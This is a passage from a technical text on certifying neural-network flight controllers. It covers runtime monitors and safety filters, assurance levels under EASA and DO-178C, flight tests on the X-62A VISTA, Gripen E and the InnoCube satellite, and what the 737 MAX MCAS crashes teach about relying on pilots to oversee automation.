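The monitor's calculations also take time. Henzinger and colleagues derive a timing rule for a monitor that predicts where the vehicle could go. If the monitor takes a reading every ε seconds and the vehicle needs h seconds to reach safety, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε. The two extra intervals allow for the calculation and the wait for the next result. With readings every 50 milliseconds and a recovery that takes 4.6 seconds, each check must cover 4.7 seconds. But the range of places the aeroplane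 could reach grows quickly over that time, so a cautious prediction may trigger the backup when nothing is wrong.

### Correcting commands instead of switching

A switch leaves the network alone until the last moment and then replaces it completely. A filter checks every command and changes it only as much as safety requires. It uses a barrier function B, which is positive while the vehicle is safe, and chooses the command u that minimises

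(u − u_net)² subject to dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where u_net is the network's command. The condition, the same one that a barrier certificate has to meet, becomes stricter as B approaches zero.

Spacecraft docking gives a simple example. A common version of the problem uses a 12-kilogram craft with 1-newton thrusters, which must approach no faster than 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance. At 100 metres, the limit is 0.4 metres per second. If B is the limit minus the present speed and α(B) is 0.1B, a filter would treat a network that always asks to speed up by 0.01 metres per second squared like this (ignoring orbital effects):

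| Speed (m/s) | B (m/s) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Acceleration flown (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0196 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0094 | 0.0094 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.0008 | −0.0008 |

When the craft reaches the limit, the filter can slow it using only about 1% of the available thrust, and the approach continues. A switch would instead hand control to a backup controller, which might abandon the docking.

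Jain and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024, led by Dunlap and McQuinn, that put barrier-function filters around networks trained by reinforcement learning to dock with and inspect other spacecraft. Inspection is harder for a filter because several limits can apply at once. The craft may have to keep its distance from the target, point its camera away from the Sun and keep its solar panels facing the Sun. Sometimes no single command meets all the limits, even if each is easy to meet separately, so the designer has to decide in advance which one to relax.

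A filter that is on during training may also keep the network from learning to avoid unsafe commands, because those commands never lead to a crash. The finished network may then depend on the filter throughout the flight. The developer can subtract points during training each time the filter corrects a command, and should also test the network with the filter off to see how often it needs correcting.

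A filter suits the altitude hold less well than it suits the spacecraft. It needs a good model of how the elevator affects B and has to finish an optimisation every 50 milliseconds in level A software, whereas a switch needs only the formula for H and a backup that works. With a filter, though, passengers would feel a series of small corrections instead of a sudden pull-up.

### Auto GCAS

The strongest evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes over from human pilots. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed it, and it entered service on the Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014. It repeatedly simulates an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at 5 g, and compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre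 and then returns control to the pilot.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a supersonic dive.

Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked its goals in this order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground. They counted an activation as a nuisance if it came while a competent pilot would still be content to continue. The system has to wait until any competent pilot would have pulled up, but act before recovery becomes impossible.

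A fighter can start its recovery late because it can pull up hard. From a descent of 100 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up, which leaves about 4 g after supporting the aircraft's weight, stops the descent in about 130 metres. An airliner with only 0.5 g to spare needs about 1,020 metres, so it has to start much earlier, when the pilot may still have good reason to keep descending. Altitude hold is an easier case, because pilots don't engage it to dive.

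The saves show that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft without any model of why its main controller failed. The saves alone are not enough to calculate the system's failure rate, which also requires a count of the times it should have acted and did not. Pilots very rarely need rescuing, but a poorly trained network might need it far more often and from stranger positions.

### Safety nets

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a detailed study of the safety net, the small table that corrects a network's known mistakes. In flight, a checking program looks up the current input in the table and uses the stored answer if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

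The study used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. Each had a complete table of correct advisories, so the researchers could check the networks at every point in it. Of the network sizes they tried, three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best. Training the networks only to pick the best advisory, not to reproduce the scores of all the others, cut the typical number of exceptions by at least a factor of ten.

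| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems fit in the memory of a recent flight management computer and produce outputs far faster than the once-a-second updates ACAS X needs. With the exceptions added, every output matches the table.

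Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective LM-04, on performance with new inputs, because no input on the grid is new. But real aircraft fly between grid points, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu avoided this by using formal verification to compare the network with the table across whole regions. It covered 304,000 regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time remaining.

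The memory savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, stored at one byte per advisory, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Each list would be less than half the size of that system's safety net and would need no neural network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that denser storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but storing two advisories per byte would also halve the plain list. The study shows that the method gives the right answers. Whether it would save memory on a full-scale ACAS X remains open, and the researchers warn against using their sizes to estimate the size of a full-scale system.

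A safety net would not work for the altitude hold. With 41 values for each of its six inputs, the grid would have about 4.8 billion points, and the developer would need the correct elevator command at every one. The requirements do not give these commands. An existing autopilot could supply them, but if it is fast enough to run on board, the aeroplane could use it directly.

### Does a monitor lower the network's level?

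A monitor is most valuable to an applicant if it allows the network a lower assurance level. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examine common aviation architectures with machine learning added. They note that engineers have relatively little guidance on how the choice of architecture affects safety requirements or how easy the system is to assure. Existing standards do contain some rules on this.

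DO-178C allows the level of monitored software to drop to the level set for loss of its function. The monitor itself takes the level of the worst failure it guards against. The developer also has to show that the monitor detects the relevant faults in all necessary conditions, and that no single failure can both cause the danger and disable the monitor. Losing altitude hold in cruise is a minor failure because the pilot can fly by hand, so on this rule alone the network could be at level D.

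ARP4754B, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems (ED-79B in Europe), sets a higher minimum level. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts, the developer can put one at level A and the other no lower than C, or both at B. The parts need separate requirements, so that one wrong requirement cannot cause errors in both, and separate development, so that they don't share a design mistake. EASA will not initially accept a network at level B, so the remaining option is a network at level C protected by a monitor and backup at level A.

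A monitor and backup controller can help a system meet a safety limit that is too strict to verify by testing the network alone. Suppose the backup must take over from the network once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that simulation can realistically check, and hardware faults leave the monitor or backup unavailable for one hour in 100,000. If these events are independent, they coincide once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic failure. But if one takeover in a hundred is needed because ice has blocked a probe that the monitor also uses, the network and monitor fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times worse than the limit. Giving the monitor separate sensors is therefore as important as getting its software right.

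The monitor also lowers the network's level only for the failure it prevents. In the 400-foot example, it saves the aeroplane, but everyone on board is in free fall for about two and a half seconds. Anyone not wearing a seat belt could be seriously injured, which is a hazardous failure condition and would put the network at level B, so the designer still needs the 0.2 g limiter. The limiter restricts the size of a wrong command and the monitor restricts how long its effects can build up. Together they make a good technical case for level C.

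EASA may not accept that case automatically. Until it has more experience, EASA rules out in Issue 2 any reduction in assurance level for items within a machine-learning constituent. Read strictly, that includes a reduction justified by an outside monitor, because the network is always inside a constituent. The altitude hold's network would then stay at level A, and EASA would not accept it. On a narrower reading, the rule only forbids giving an item a lower level than its constituent, and engineers can take the monitor into account when they assign the constituent's level. Bezzecchi and colleagues lean towards the narrower reading when they write that the network must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. Since the project depends on the answer, the applicant should get EASA's interpretation in a certification review item before building anything.

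The FAA has not published an equivalent rule. The Collins cruise-level adviser doesn't set a precedent either, because its network is level D and no monitor is needed to justify that level. An applicant could argue for a monitored design in an issue paper.

EASA's limits also discourage using a second network as the monitor. Developers often want to use unsupervised learning to detect unfamiliar inputs, but EASA initially accepts such models only at level D. A network trained with supervised learning can reach level C at most. Neither could be the level A monitor, although either could give the crew an extra warning.

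EASA may offer a different kind of credit in future. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed Issue 3, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required level reduced by one. A dedicated EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor. A level B controller could drop to C, but the developer would have to show a benefit in service, not just add a monitor. The post is unofficial and the proposal was not final when EASA consulted on it, so applicants cannot rely on the reduction yet.

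### How the protection can fail

The monitor can switch too late even if its software is correct, because the 51-metre calculation assumes flat ground. At 150 knots over ground that rises by 5%, the gap between the aircraft and the ground closes about 4 metres per second faster, and the height needed grows to 70 metres. A monitor that measures descent from air pressure would not detect the rising ground, so the monitor needs a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, or a terrain map.

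Switching repeatedly can be almost as bad. The backup pulls the aeroplane up, the monitor detects that it is safe and returns control, and the faulty network dives again, putting the passengers and structure through another pull-up. The switching can also build up an oscillation. The usual remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away, or to keep the network disconnected for the rest of the flight. Keeping it disconnected does little harm on an aeroplane whose pilots can fly by hand, but it could end a drone's mission.

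A less obvious problem is that the backup may be unable to recover from where the network has taken the aeroplane. Engineers normally test a conventional controller from conditions that pilots and other conventional controllers produce. A learned controller might leave the aeroplane at 130 knots with the nose high and the centre of gravity near its rear limit, where the backup's pull-up could stall the wings. The backup also has to work when the network misbehaves in ways nobody has seen, so testing it only with the finished network would not be enough. Engineers can replace the network in simulation with a program that sends the most harmful commands it can find, then check that the backup recovers from every state in which the monitor lets it take over. If the backup fails from some of those states, engineers have to make the monitor switch earlier or keep the network out of that part of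 the domain.

Some tasks have no safe fallback. A small drone over an empty field can land or cut its motors, but a passenger aeroplane has to keep flying, and an unstable one needs constant correction to do so. Suppose a pitch error in an unstable aircraft doubles every quarter of a second without control. During a half-second handover, a 3-degree error would grow to 12 degrees, which may be more than the backup can correct. The backup would therefore have to run continuously and take over within a cycle or two.

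Engineers can use a backup controller if they have a conventional inner loop that can stabilise the aircraft throughout its domain. The network can then improve the handling, and the conventional loop can take over if the network makes a mistake. But if engineers chose a network because no conventional controller could do the job, as might happen with a badly damaged aircraft, they have nothing to switch to. The network would then have to meet level A on its own, which EASA does not yet accept.

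## Testing in flight

Simulated hours and closed-loop proofs both depend on a model of the aeroplane, and engineers need real flights to find out where the model is wrong. They therefore have to fly the network before they know how well it will perform, so they start in conditions where a mistake would do the least harm and work towards the most dangerous ones.

### From the laboratory to 400 feet

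For the altitude hold, the steps might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Step | What the team does | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Connects the flight computer to a simulated aeroplane | Late commands; feet confused with metres |
| Ground runs | Lets the network move the elevator of the parked aeroplane, and practises disconnecting it | Reversed signs; vibration that reaches the pitch-rate sensor |
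| Shadow flights | Flies on the existing autopilot while the network calculates commands that go nowhere | Sensor readings unlike those in training |
| First engagement | Gives the network the elevator for ten seconds at a time at 20,000 feet in calm air, with the limiter set to 0.05 g | Drift; oscillation |
| Height changes | Selects changes of 50, 200 and then 500 feet, with the limiter at 0.2 g | Overshoot; slow settling |
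| Wider conditions | Varies speed, weight and centre of gravity one at a time, then together | Weak corners of the domain |
| Lower heights | Repeats the tests at 10,000, 5,000, 1,500 and finally 400 feet | Trouble with low-level turbulence |

Shadow flights are cheap and safe, but they are open-loop tests. The autopilot determines the aeroplane's motion, so the network's errors never affect its next inputs. A network that would make the aeroplane oscillate if it controlled the elevator can look perfect in a shadow flight.

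Height gives the safety pilot time to disconnect the network. The full nose-down command that crashed the aeroplane from 400 feet is survivable at 20,000 feet. Even if the pilot takes five seconds to react, the aeroplane loses about 400 feet before the pilot takes over and another 800 in a 1.5 g pull-up. But full elevator can overload the structure at any altitude if the aeroplane is fast enough, so the team has to test the limiter before it connects the network.

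A human pilot can do that testing by playing the part of a bad controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Conventional software blended the pilot's commands with a planned escape turn as the aircraft neared a limit. The pilot tried to break through a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700. These limits were artificial, so crossing them would have done no harm. Over five flights and 14 tests, the software kept the aircraft within its height limits and away from a virtual fence.

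In the load test, the pilot commanded far more than the 4 g limit, and the aircraft exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g. The overshoot was harmless, but simulation with the simplified model used for the design could not have revealed it, because in that model no overshoot can occur when software caps the command.

The team should compare each flight with the simulator's prediction as well as with the requirements. Suppose the simulator predicts a peak pitch rate of 1 degree per second after a 200-foot height change, and the aeroplane reaches 2. The flight may still meet the settling-time requirement, but the team should stop before the next, harder test, because the prediction for that test comes from the same simulator.

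### What software commands on VISTA

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used VISTA for decades to imitate other aircraft. VISTA's simulation system runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan, its supplier. A newer interface from Lockheed Martin also lets autonomous software fly the aircraft.

In the 2024 tests, the experimental software sent two commands through this interface, a roll rate and a load factor (how many g the aircraft should pull). The interface converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and conventional lower-level software calculated how to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

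A network connected this way decides where the aircraft goes and how hard it turns, while conventional control laws keep it stable. VISTA flights therefore provide useful evidence about learned outer loops but very little about learned inner loops. A poor outer loop can still fly the aircraft into the ground, or make it weave by commanding each turn too late. The example altitude hold does the work of both loops, because it commands the elevator itself.

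VISTA also has an automatic protection system that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. The school did not change this system when it upgraded the aircraft to carry machine learning.

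### The ACE flights, 2022 to 2024

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used VISTA for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which trained AI agents to dogfight. According to SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA skipped a planned phase with small-scale aircraft and went straight to the full-size jet.

The first campaign, shared with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme, consisted of 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* explains that all the opponents were simulated, so an agent that misjudged its distance from an opponent could not collide with it. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes.

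ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In a video released with a programme update and quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the school's commandant said the agents controlled the aircraft's "flight path". That fits the arrangement Singletary and colleagues describe, so the agents probably commanded manoeuvres while conventional software moved the control surfaces.

Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the aircraft overnight and flew again the next morning. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

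In September 2023, VISTA flew against a real, piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the aircraft were 1.1 seconds apart. A safety pilot could hardly notice and correct a wrong turn in that time, so the team had to plan the separation before the pass began. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, lists descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft among the criteria for breaking off a fight.

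Shield AI tested its agents in simulation and then on aircraft hardware before flying them, but flight still did not match simulation exactly. Pilots reported that the agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. The agent had done well on the training measures, but these did not include how safe or manageable the approach felt to a pilot.

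*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover earlier flights or include a count of automatic safety trips. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in VISTA while AI agents flew it against a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot in the back seat touched the controls.

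### Live sensors and standard F-16s in 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists what VISTA's AI flights had not yet covered, including real sensors and uncooperative opponents.

In April 2026 the Air Force tested an AI agent with live sensor data in a programme called HAVE HEAT, which it made public on 4 August. The agent used data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet, and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data, which programmers can make as clean as they want, whereas a real sensor can lose the target or report it late.

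The agent directed the aircraft's manoeuvres, but nothing in Ryan's report or the Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, suggests that it replaced the conventional control laws. The new evidence is therefore about the link from sensor to manoeuvre. Neither account gives the number of intercepts attempted, so it is hard to work out a success rate.

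A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on VISTA and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their operators set. Engineers finished the ground tests for both programmes within three months.

VISTA is a single aircraft, so the Air Force and DARPA have also modified a group of standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM. The tests followed the usual build-up. Pilots flew the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check that the new equipment worked, and AI agents began flying about a month later with pilots monitoring them (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

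DARPA (2026) said in July that the team had automated the flight controls without changing the jet's core software. The pilot uses a switch to choose between human and AI control. The agents therefore appear to work through the F-16's existing control laws, as on VISTA. DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use these aircraft to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range. Those flights will test coordination and decisions based on incomplete information, but will add little evidence about whether a network can stabilise an aircraft.

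### The Gripen E flights

In Europe, Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter in 2025. Saab (2025) reported three flights, beginning on 28 May, in which Centaur took control of the aircraft, flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D.

Accounts differ on whether the pilot or Centaur moved the controls. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that a pilot followed Centaur's commands, which would make Centaur an adviser. Saab's statement is more direct evidence, and it fits the account in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, where a safety pilot was on board to take over if needed.

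In either case, Centaur chose manoeuvres. According to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot*, the Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its mission software. Saab could therefore add the agent without changing the software that moves the control surfaces, and can update the agent without repeating the approval of the control laws. This also means the flights did not test a learned replacement for those laws.

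### A satellite with no pilot

The University of Würzburg's learned controller for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, commanded the actuators directly. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation (*LeLaR*, 2025). The network has three hidden layers of 64 units, one layer more than the example altitude hold. Once a second, it sets the torque on three reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. The only conventional software between the network and the wheels caps their torque and speed.

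Nobody was on board to take over, so the team limited each test. At first it could run tests only while the satellite was in radio contact, for up to about 12 minutes at a time. On 30 October 2025, the network turned the satellite to its target in 114 seconds and held it within one degree for more than four and a half minutes. The team later doubled the torque limit, raised the wheel-speed limits by 40 to 50%, and let the satellite run stored commands unattended for up to 15 minutes. It also retrained the network to suit the new limits.

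An independent monitor called the Safety Cage could switch the network off, for example if the InnoCube satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second. The satellite would then stop sending commands to its actuators and drift. Drifting is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling.

The real wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. They took up to about 20 seconds to start and sometimes did not respond to commands at low speed, and their speed readings occasionally jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The network still reached its target in all seven manoeuvres of a test on 17 December, but it took longer than in simulation. In six of them, the satellite started almost at rest and had 120 seconds for each turn. It pointed steadily at the target for 24 to 76 of those seconds, compared with 82 to 84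 in simulation.

Djebko and colleagues judge the controller mainly by its accuracy after it has settled, because the movement before that is hard to repeat in orbit. For an altitude hold with a settling-time requirement, the time it takes to settle would matter more. The accuracy figures come from the same gyroscopes that the controller used, with no outside reference, so they would not reveal a slow drift in the gyroscopes.

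InnoCube is better evidence than the fighter flights that a network trained in simulation can control real actuators. But its task is much more forgiving than flying an aeroplane, because a satellite left uncontrolled for a second keeps turning at nearly the same rate, while an unstable aircraft could go out of control in that time.

### Permission to fly an experiment

An authority can grant a military clearance to software that nobody trusts yet, because the clearance covers only particular flights under particular protections. Gray called VISTA's agents "completely unproven robots" but also said that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. Both statements can be true because the safety trips, the altitude and the pilots kept the flights safe.

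VISTA was used this way long before it carried AI. Gray says in Edwards Air Force Base's *X62A Vista* that it let almost a thousand students and staff practise testing aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities". If someone replaced an agent's trained weights with random numbers, the flight would be useless, but most of the argument for its safety would still hold. Permission to fly an agent is therefore weak evidence that its trained weights are any good.

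Civil regulators make the same distinction. The FAA issues experimental certificates for research and development but bars holders from carrying passengers for hire. EASA issues a permit to fly for an aircraft that has not been shown to meet the normal rules but can fly safely under defined conditions. The altitude hold's developer could obtain such permission for tests at 20,000 feet with a safety pilot ready to disconnect the network, even if EASA would refuse to certify the network for passenger flights.

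Approving a design is a much larger commitment because it covers every aeroplane built to that design, flown by ordinary crews throughout its permitted conditions for years. Those crews do not expect a failure on every flight, and they have to descend below 20,000 feet to land. The approval also applies to one fixed version. On VISTA, engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours because the protections stayed the same, but new weights on a certified aeroplane change the design, so the developer has to show that the aeroplane still meets the rules.

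For certification, the developer also has to flight-test the frozen network on an aeroplane that matches the design, following a test plan agreed with the regulator. An early experimental flight can help the developer decide what to put in that plan, but it can't replace the certification tests if the network or the aircraft has changed since.

The ACE dogfights show that a well-protected team can experiment safely with this kind of AI. Kohler's article on ACE goes too far when it presents them as proof that aviation can use it safely. Supporting that broader claim would require either a good record from the agents in conditions where nothing else could catch their mistakes, or strong evidence from other sources that they rarely make any.

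### What the flight hours can support

The numbers are small. The table gives the highest failure rate still consistent with the results at 95% confidence, assuming that every trial succeeded and that the software never changed. The December 2022 figure comes from a Lockheed Martin release, carried in I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*, that puts the AI's flying time at more than 17 hours.

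| Tests | Trials | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA, December 2022 | 17 hours | One failure every 6 hours |
| ACE, 2022 to 2023 | 21 flights | 13% of flights |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | 27 intercepts | 11% of intercepts |
| InnoCube, 17 December 2025 | 7 manoeuvres | 35% of manoeuvres |

Even these limits are too low for ACE. Its engineers retrained the agents daily, so the 21 flights tested a series of different controllers, some perhaps only once. HAVE HEAT's limit would be higher if the agent attempted any intercepts beyond the 27 it completed.

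The Test Pilot School told Janes (2021) that it hoped to fly VISTA for about 150 hours a year. At that rate, it would take 2,000 years to accumulate the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support the limit for a major failure condition.

Test flights are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a fault appears in one flight out of ten, 21 flights have an 89% chance of revealing it, but the chance is only 2% if the fault appears in one flight out of a thousand.

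Flight tests are also a good way to check the simulator, because a single result can be enough to prove a model wrong. If the elevator's measured effect stays within the training range at every corner of the domain, the altitude hold's millions of simulated hours become more credible. If it falls outside that range at even one corner, the team has to retrain the network and repeat the simulated tests before flying there again.

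## Deciding what the human must oversee

The safety pilots on VISTA were ready for trouble on every flight, whereas airline pilots spend thousands of hours beside automation that works. A safety assessment may still rely on airline pilots to step in when the automation fails. Relying on them means claiming that the pilot will notice the fault, understand what to do, act in time, and still have the means to recover.

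All four have to be true. If each is true 95% of the time, given that the ones before it are, the pilot saves the aeroplane 81% of the time. Suppose the altitude hold has a dangerous fault once in 100,000 flight hours and only the pilot can prevent a crash. The aeroplane would then crash about once in 540,000 hours, a rate nearly 2,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. A pilot is therefore no substitute for a level A monitor. A developer can more reasonably claim that a pilot will keep a mild fault from becoming a serious one, but that claim also needs evidence.

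### The assumption behind MCAS

These claims failed in the well-documented case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) followed written rules and used no machine learning, but Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots in the way that an assessment of a learned controller might.

MCAS was meant to improve the aeroplane's handling when the wings met the air at a steep angle. If a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, one sensor read far too high and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aeroplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

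In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls without needing a special procedure, and immediately use the trim switches to remove the extra force. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, pilots would follow a memorised procedure to disconnect its electric motor with two cutout switches.

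Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator by making the stabiliser move on its own, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that caused the movement on the real flights. That sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

| Flight | Sensor error | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
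| Lion Air, the evening before the first crash | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few completely | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Partly countered the first movement, fully countered the second, then used the cutout switches | 157 deaths |

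All three crews noticed that something was wrong but found it harder to understand what. MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later, so it did not look like the continuous movement that Boeing expected pilots to recognise. The flight manuals did not mention MCAS. On the flight that landed safely, a third pilot riding in the cockpit warned the captain that the aeroplane was diving.

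The crews were also slower than Boeing had assumed. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that, according to the final investigation, the assessment allowed three seconds and both Lion Air crews took about eight. If the stabiliser takes ten seconds to move 2.5 degrees at a steady rate, it moves 0.75 degrees in three seconds and 2 degrees in eight.

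The Ethiopian crew used the right switches to disconnect the electric trim motor but still lost the aeroplane. The stabiliser stayed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the aeroplane level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed brief electric trim movements, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. AirInsight quotes the Lion Air investigators' finding that, contrary to Boeing's assumption, repeated MCAS activations could leave the aeroplane too far out of trim for the elevator alone to correct.

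Boeing told the NTSB that the simulator tests included MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it was allowed to, but the Lion Air investigators found that no test reached the 2.5-degree limit. By both accounts, the tests left out the accompanying warnings. The investigators also found that Boeing had not considered repeated MCAS activations. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* traces the three-second assumption to FAA guidance and quotes the investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect and inconsistent with a rating of "major".

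A wrong assumption about pilots can therefore do more damage than a wrong number elsewhere in the assessment, because it can lower the severity rating that the rest of the assessment depends on. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, which would have been much harder to justify under a more severe rating.

### How well people watch reliable automation

The eight-second figure comes from two crews facing one kind of fault, so it cannot serve as a general figure for pilots. Laboratory experiments help explain why people respond late or not at all.

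In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published two experiments with 40 volunteers, who flew a simple simulation on a personal computer in half-hour sessions. In the first, the volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. In the second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly all the malfunctions that the system missed.

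The volunteers could spot the malfunctions, but they paid less attention when the automation was steady and they had other work to do. A desktop experiment cannot show how often airline crews would miss a malfunction, because crews have more training, a second pilot to check them, and automation that fails far less often. If the altitude hold has one dangerous fault in 100,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would encounter one about every 125 years.

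The developer should therefore measure how line pilots respond in a full cockpit simulator. The crews would fly ordinary trips without knowing that the network would fail. Some would get a sudden nose-down command and others a slow drift, each with every warning that the underlying fault would cause. If 59 crews out of 59 recover from a given fault, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar crews would. The slowest reaction times are more useful than the average, because slow crews are more likely to crash.

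In 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop robust methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and to make those methods part of design certification. The board noted that suitable research had existed for years, but manufacturers did not commonly use it and the rules did not require it.

### Time available and time needed

The altitude hold's rating depends on the pilot responding quickly. In the limited-authority design, the network was rated level C because a pilot who responded after three seconds lost only about 60 feet. With an eight-second response and the same gentle pull-up, the aeroplane loses 412 feet, so it hits the ground if it started at 400 feet.

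The time available can be calculated for any height. If a fault accelerates the aeroplane downwards at a, and the pilot then accelerates it upwards at b, the latest moment to start the recovery is

T = √[2H / (a(1 + a/b))]

where H is the height that the aeroplane can afford to lose. The next table assumes level flight at the start, a 1.5 g pull-up without the limiter and a 1.2 g pull-up with it. In cruise, H is 1,000 feet, the usual vertical distance to the next aeroplane's level. The lowest height, 60 metres or about 200 feet, is where crews on many approaches decide whether to land. It is below the altitude hold's operating domain, so the last row shows what would happen if the developer extended it.

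| Starting point | No limiter, full nose-down | With the 0.2 g limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 4.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| 400 feet | 2.9 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| 60 metres | 2.0 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

Without the limiter, even a three-second response is too slow at both low heights. In cruise it is fast enough in theory, but the structure could fail before the pilot responds. With the limiter, a pilot in cruise has time to look at the instruments and work out what is wrong. At 60 metres with the limiter, a three-second response leaves 42 metres of height, but within eight seconds the aeroplane hits the ground.

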